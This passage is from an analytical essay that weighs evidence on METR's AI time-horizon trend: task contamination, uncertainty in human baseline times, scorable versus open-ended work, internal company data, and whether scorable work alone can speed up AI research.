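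Witkin's other example of an uneven error is contamination, where models may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in TH1. Of those 35, eleven had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. This could inflate measured growth if newer models have learned more of that material. But removing every task with public text shortened Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by less than half.

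Witkin also objects that METR's confidence intervals ignored the uncertainty in the human times, which he expected to be enormous. ErnestScribbler has since included that uncertainty, which widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14%. Witkin would reply that no such calculation can correct for recruiting baseliners largely through METR's professional network. He has a point, because ErnestScribbler's method can account for having few baseliners but cannot show how a different group would have performed.

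### What the defense of the slope covers

Kwa does not defend the exact horizons. He writes that he has no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He considers the most important numbers to be the slope of the long-run trend and the date when the trend reaches one working month. In January, he put that date at 2030.

He argues that because the horizons span several orders of magnitude, errors at either end have little effect on the slope. For example, it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. A line through only GPT-2 and o3, which are about six years apart, would give a doubling time of 5.3 months in the first case and 6.5 months in the second. A line fitted to the models in between as well would change less.

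This is a good answer to most complaints about human times, but a weaker one to the argument about scorable tasks. If training on scorable tasks helps mainly with such tasks, each new model's horizon will be more inflated than the last. The published slope would then accurately measure progress on scorable tasks but be a poor guide to progress on other tasks.

The slope has also changed. At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon of one working month would arrive in mid-2027 rather than 2030. In January 2026, the older trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra set her median forecast at 24 hours because progress might have sped up. By November, the leading agents had reached about a working week. Forecasts based on the slope have so far underestimated progress, although METR checked them on scorable tasks.

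The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the faster growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of developers' computing budgets and could no longer grow faster than the rest. If the extra growth came from this training and was mostly confined to scorable tasks, the published trend would slow toward the trend for tasks in general. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

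### Hour-long horizons and hour-long jobs

Another way to test the published horizons is to look for their effects in the economy. When the best horizon was about an hour, Epoch AI asked why AI had not automated most of the work that takes people an hour or less, such as writing emails. It gave three main reasons: horizons vary by field, real work requires high reliability, and real tasks are hard to separate from one another.

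Epoch AI cites the researcher Tamay Besiroglu's point that if someone had measured time horizons on chess, computers of the early 1990s would have appeared able to do tasks that take people hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings to time is speculative. Still, chess is about as easy to score as a task can be, and decades of progress on it brought little progress on anything else. Today's agents differ from chess programs in that the same model writes code, solves math problems and answers emails, and training on one of these often improves the others.

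Epoch AI estimated that a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability would shrink to less than a minute at 99%. One reply is that people are unreliable too, since METR's baseliners succeeded on only about half of the hour-long tasks. Epoch AI answers that many of these failures came from boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise, and so are weak evidence of how a professional would do at work.

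The emails are the clearest example of why tasks are hard to separate from their context. The essay considers messages its author received over the previous year. To answer one about a possible job, an AI would need to know whether the author wanted the job and had time for a call. To follow up on a project, it would need to know what the author and the other person had discussed. Without this context, an AI could fail at these tasks even if it wrote well.

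The same missing knowledge also makes such an email hard to score. A program could check that the reply is polite and proposes a free time slot, but it could judge whether the reply should accept the invitation only if the task writer stated the author's preferences. The agent would then no longer have to find them out. In this case, requiring a scoring function and requiring a self-contained task remove the same difficulty.

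But slow automation is weak evidence about ability. If an email takes four minutes to write and three to explain to an assistant, even a perfect assistant saves only one minute. Companies also need time to reorganize their work, however capable agents are. Epoch AI considered whether people were underusing AI and found only weak evidence on the question. Automation could therefore be slow whether the measured horizon is inflated or accurate. Epoch AI accepted that METR had found exponential progress on the kinds of tasks that software benchmarks capture, and put more weight on the doubling time than on the current horizon.

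### Trends on other machine-scored benchmarks

According to its time horizons page, METR found similar exponential growth in fields outside its own suite, but the horizons differed greatly in length. Kwa adds that horizons in math were fairly close to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models saw poorly. He estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

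This is strong evidence that no single level applies to all work. A factor of 40 to 100 (5.3 to 6.6 doublings) is larger than the factor of 6.5 in the illustration above, and it appears between fields that programs can mostly score. Premise 2 may therefore be true for many reasons unrelated to scoring.

The similar growth rates are evidence against the idea that progress is confined to software. They cannot show whether work that needs judgment is improving as fast, because these benchmarks also rely on machine scoring, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind would not change that. If developers train on checkable tasks in every field, scores could rise at a similar rate on all the benchmarks while other work improved more slowly.

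### A gap that may be growing

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, say there is "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but are concerned that most tests of whether it can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. In the first results from CRUX, their series of open-ended evaluations, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote.

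The rejections are good evidence about the size of the gap at one point in time. To show that the gap is growing, the researchers would need results from at least two generations of agents, which they could get from their planned regular evaluations of better models. METR's test of evaluation design does cover two points in time, and the best model's rating in that test rose from clearly inadequate to borderline within a year.

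Whether the gap grows also depends on how it is measured. Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours on verifiable tasks and 12 minutes on open-ended ones. After five doublings of both, the horizons are 64 hours and 6.4 hours. The difference has grown from 1.8 hours to 57.6, but the ratio is still ten. Anyone watching the two kinds of work would see the gap widen, even though the published doubling time was right for both.

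The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes a more basic objection, that benchmark scores may show only which model is better and not by how much. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether two abilities are growing equally fast. Time horizons partly avoid this problem, because an hour of human work is the same length of time on any task. But each doubling of human time need not add the same amount of difficulty, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it didn't between two and 30 minutes. Horizons on judgment work could stall or jump for the same reason. Human time is still the right scale for someone who wants to know when an agent can take over a month-long project, even if difficulty rises unevenly with time.

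Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models at 80% reliability, the METR-style horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the published trend would predict.

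The comparison is indirect because Naam did not have METR measurements for these models and estimated them from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The human times could also differ. If OpenAI's task lengths are based on its own researchers, who know the code, and METR's are based on newcomers, the two scales could differ by the factor of 5 to 18 that METR found on its own code. Dividing the 33-fold gap by that factor would leave a gap of about two- to sevenfold.

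An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, which Naam lists among the objections to his analysis. These impossible tasks affect the curve in the same way as unacceptable runs. If 10% of tasks are impossible at every length, the 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of 2.2. At 15% it shrinks by a factor of 5, and at 20% there is no 80% horizon.

OpenAI's data may show this effect. Naam's figures imply an internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of more than two hours. The 50% horizon is therefore about 12 times the 80% horizon, compared with four to six times on METR's suite. If about 13% of the internal tasks fail regardless of length, METR's usual slope would fit both figures. Those failures could come from impossible requests, missing information or work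 that researchers would not accept.

The same data give a different estimate of growth from Naam's. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% seven months later. On a logistic curve with β = 0.86, this corresponds to 1.8 doublings, or one every four months, which is close to METR's 3.6 months. The estimate is rough because researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and their choices may have changed. But Naam's comparison covers only four months, in which METR's trend predicts little more than one doubling, and noise or a change in the mix of tasks could easily hide that. OpenAI's figures are better evidence of a lower level of ability than of slower growth.

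### Whether scorable work is enough to speed up AI research

One can accept that time horizons overstate general ability and still think they measure what matters most. Much of AI research is scorable, including making a training run faster, lowering a model's loss, and fixing a broken experiment. If agents take over this part, research speeds up, and agents with better judgment arrive sooner. On this view, the consequences can be large even if agents are not good at work in general.

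There is some evidence of such a speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal data. Mowshowitz (2026) describes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems. According to Mowshowitz, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to three times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

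Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The doubled pace also refers at least partly to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. If benchmarks overstate progress on other work, a faster rise in the index may overstate how much AI progress has sped up in general.

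Simple arithmetic shows what scorable work could achieve by itself. If it makes up a share s of research time and agents do it a times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/a)

If half of research work is scorable, agents that do that half ten times faster speed up research as a whole by a factor of 1.8. Even infinitely fast agents could not raise that factor above two. If 80% of the work is scorable, the limit is five. The pace of research could therefore double without any progress on judgment, but a much larger speed-up requires either that nearly all research is scorable or that agents also get better at the work that isn't.

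In a separate note, Narayanan expects the remaining human work to slow progress in this way. Narayanan predicts that AI will do anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people do the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalize but still essential. Narayanan points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They ship products moderately faster, but it is unclear how much users have gained. OpenAI also cautioned in September that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of coding and experiments.

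Unscorable work may limit AI research less than the formula predicts, because the scorable share is not fixed. Choosing the best of ten ideas takes good judgment, but a researcher with cheap agents can try all ten and compare the results, which turns a question of taste into a scorable one. This works for ideas that an agent can test in an afternoon, but much less well for those that need a large training run, since computing power is limited. How much AI research can advance through scorable work therefore depends partly on how many research decisions can be settled by quick experiments that need little computing power.

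### Reasons horizons may understate ability

Some choices in METR's method, such as discarding failed human attempts, make horizons shorter than they should be. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours and a third gives up after eight. METR estimates the task's length as the geometric mean of the two successful times, about 2.4 hours. If the third person would have needed at least eight hours to finish, the geometric mean of all three times is at least 3.6 hours.

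Kwa defends leaving out the hours of baseliners who failed, because they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but agrees that counting those hours would make the measured tasks longer. ErnestScribbler estimates that this would add about half a doubling to horizons. Kwa says that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would add about 25% to the average task length. Both corrections are much smaller than a factor of 6.5, and METR thinks its human times are probably too long overall, because baseliners have so little context.

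Task selection may also understate agents' ability, because benchmark developers favor tasks that current models cannot yet do. If they drop two-hour tasks that models can easily do and keep those that models fail, the remaining tasks will be harder for models than ordinary scorable work of the same length.

METR may also get less out of a model than an experienced user would. Before each evaluation, it chooses an agent setup and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the agent with limits on tokens and time. A company that uses the same model every day can spend months improving its instructions and tools. Better setups could lengthen horizons on both scorable and unscorable work, so they would not necessarily narrow the gap between the two.

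Finally, a horizon describes a single run, while a user can run an agent several times and keep the best result. GPT-5 had mixed results on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If it passed half of its runs on those, four attempts would raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 65%, which corresponds to about a doubling of the horizon on the same curve. But the user has to tell which of the four results is good. A program can do this in a few seconds if the task has a reliable scoring function, but if the task is to write a research proposal, someone has to read all four.
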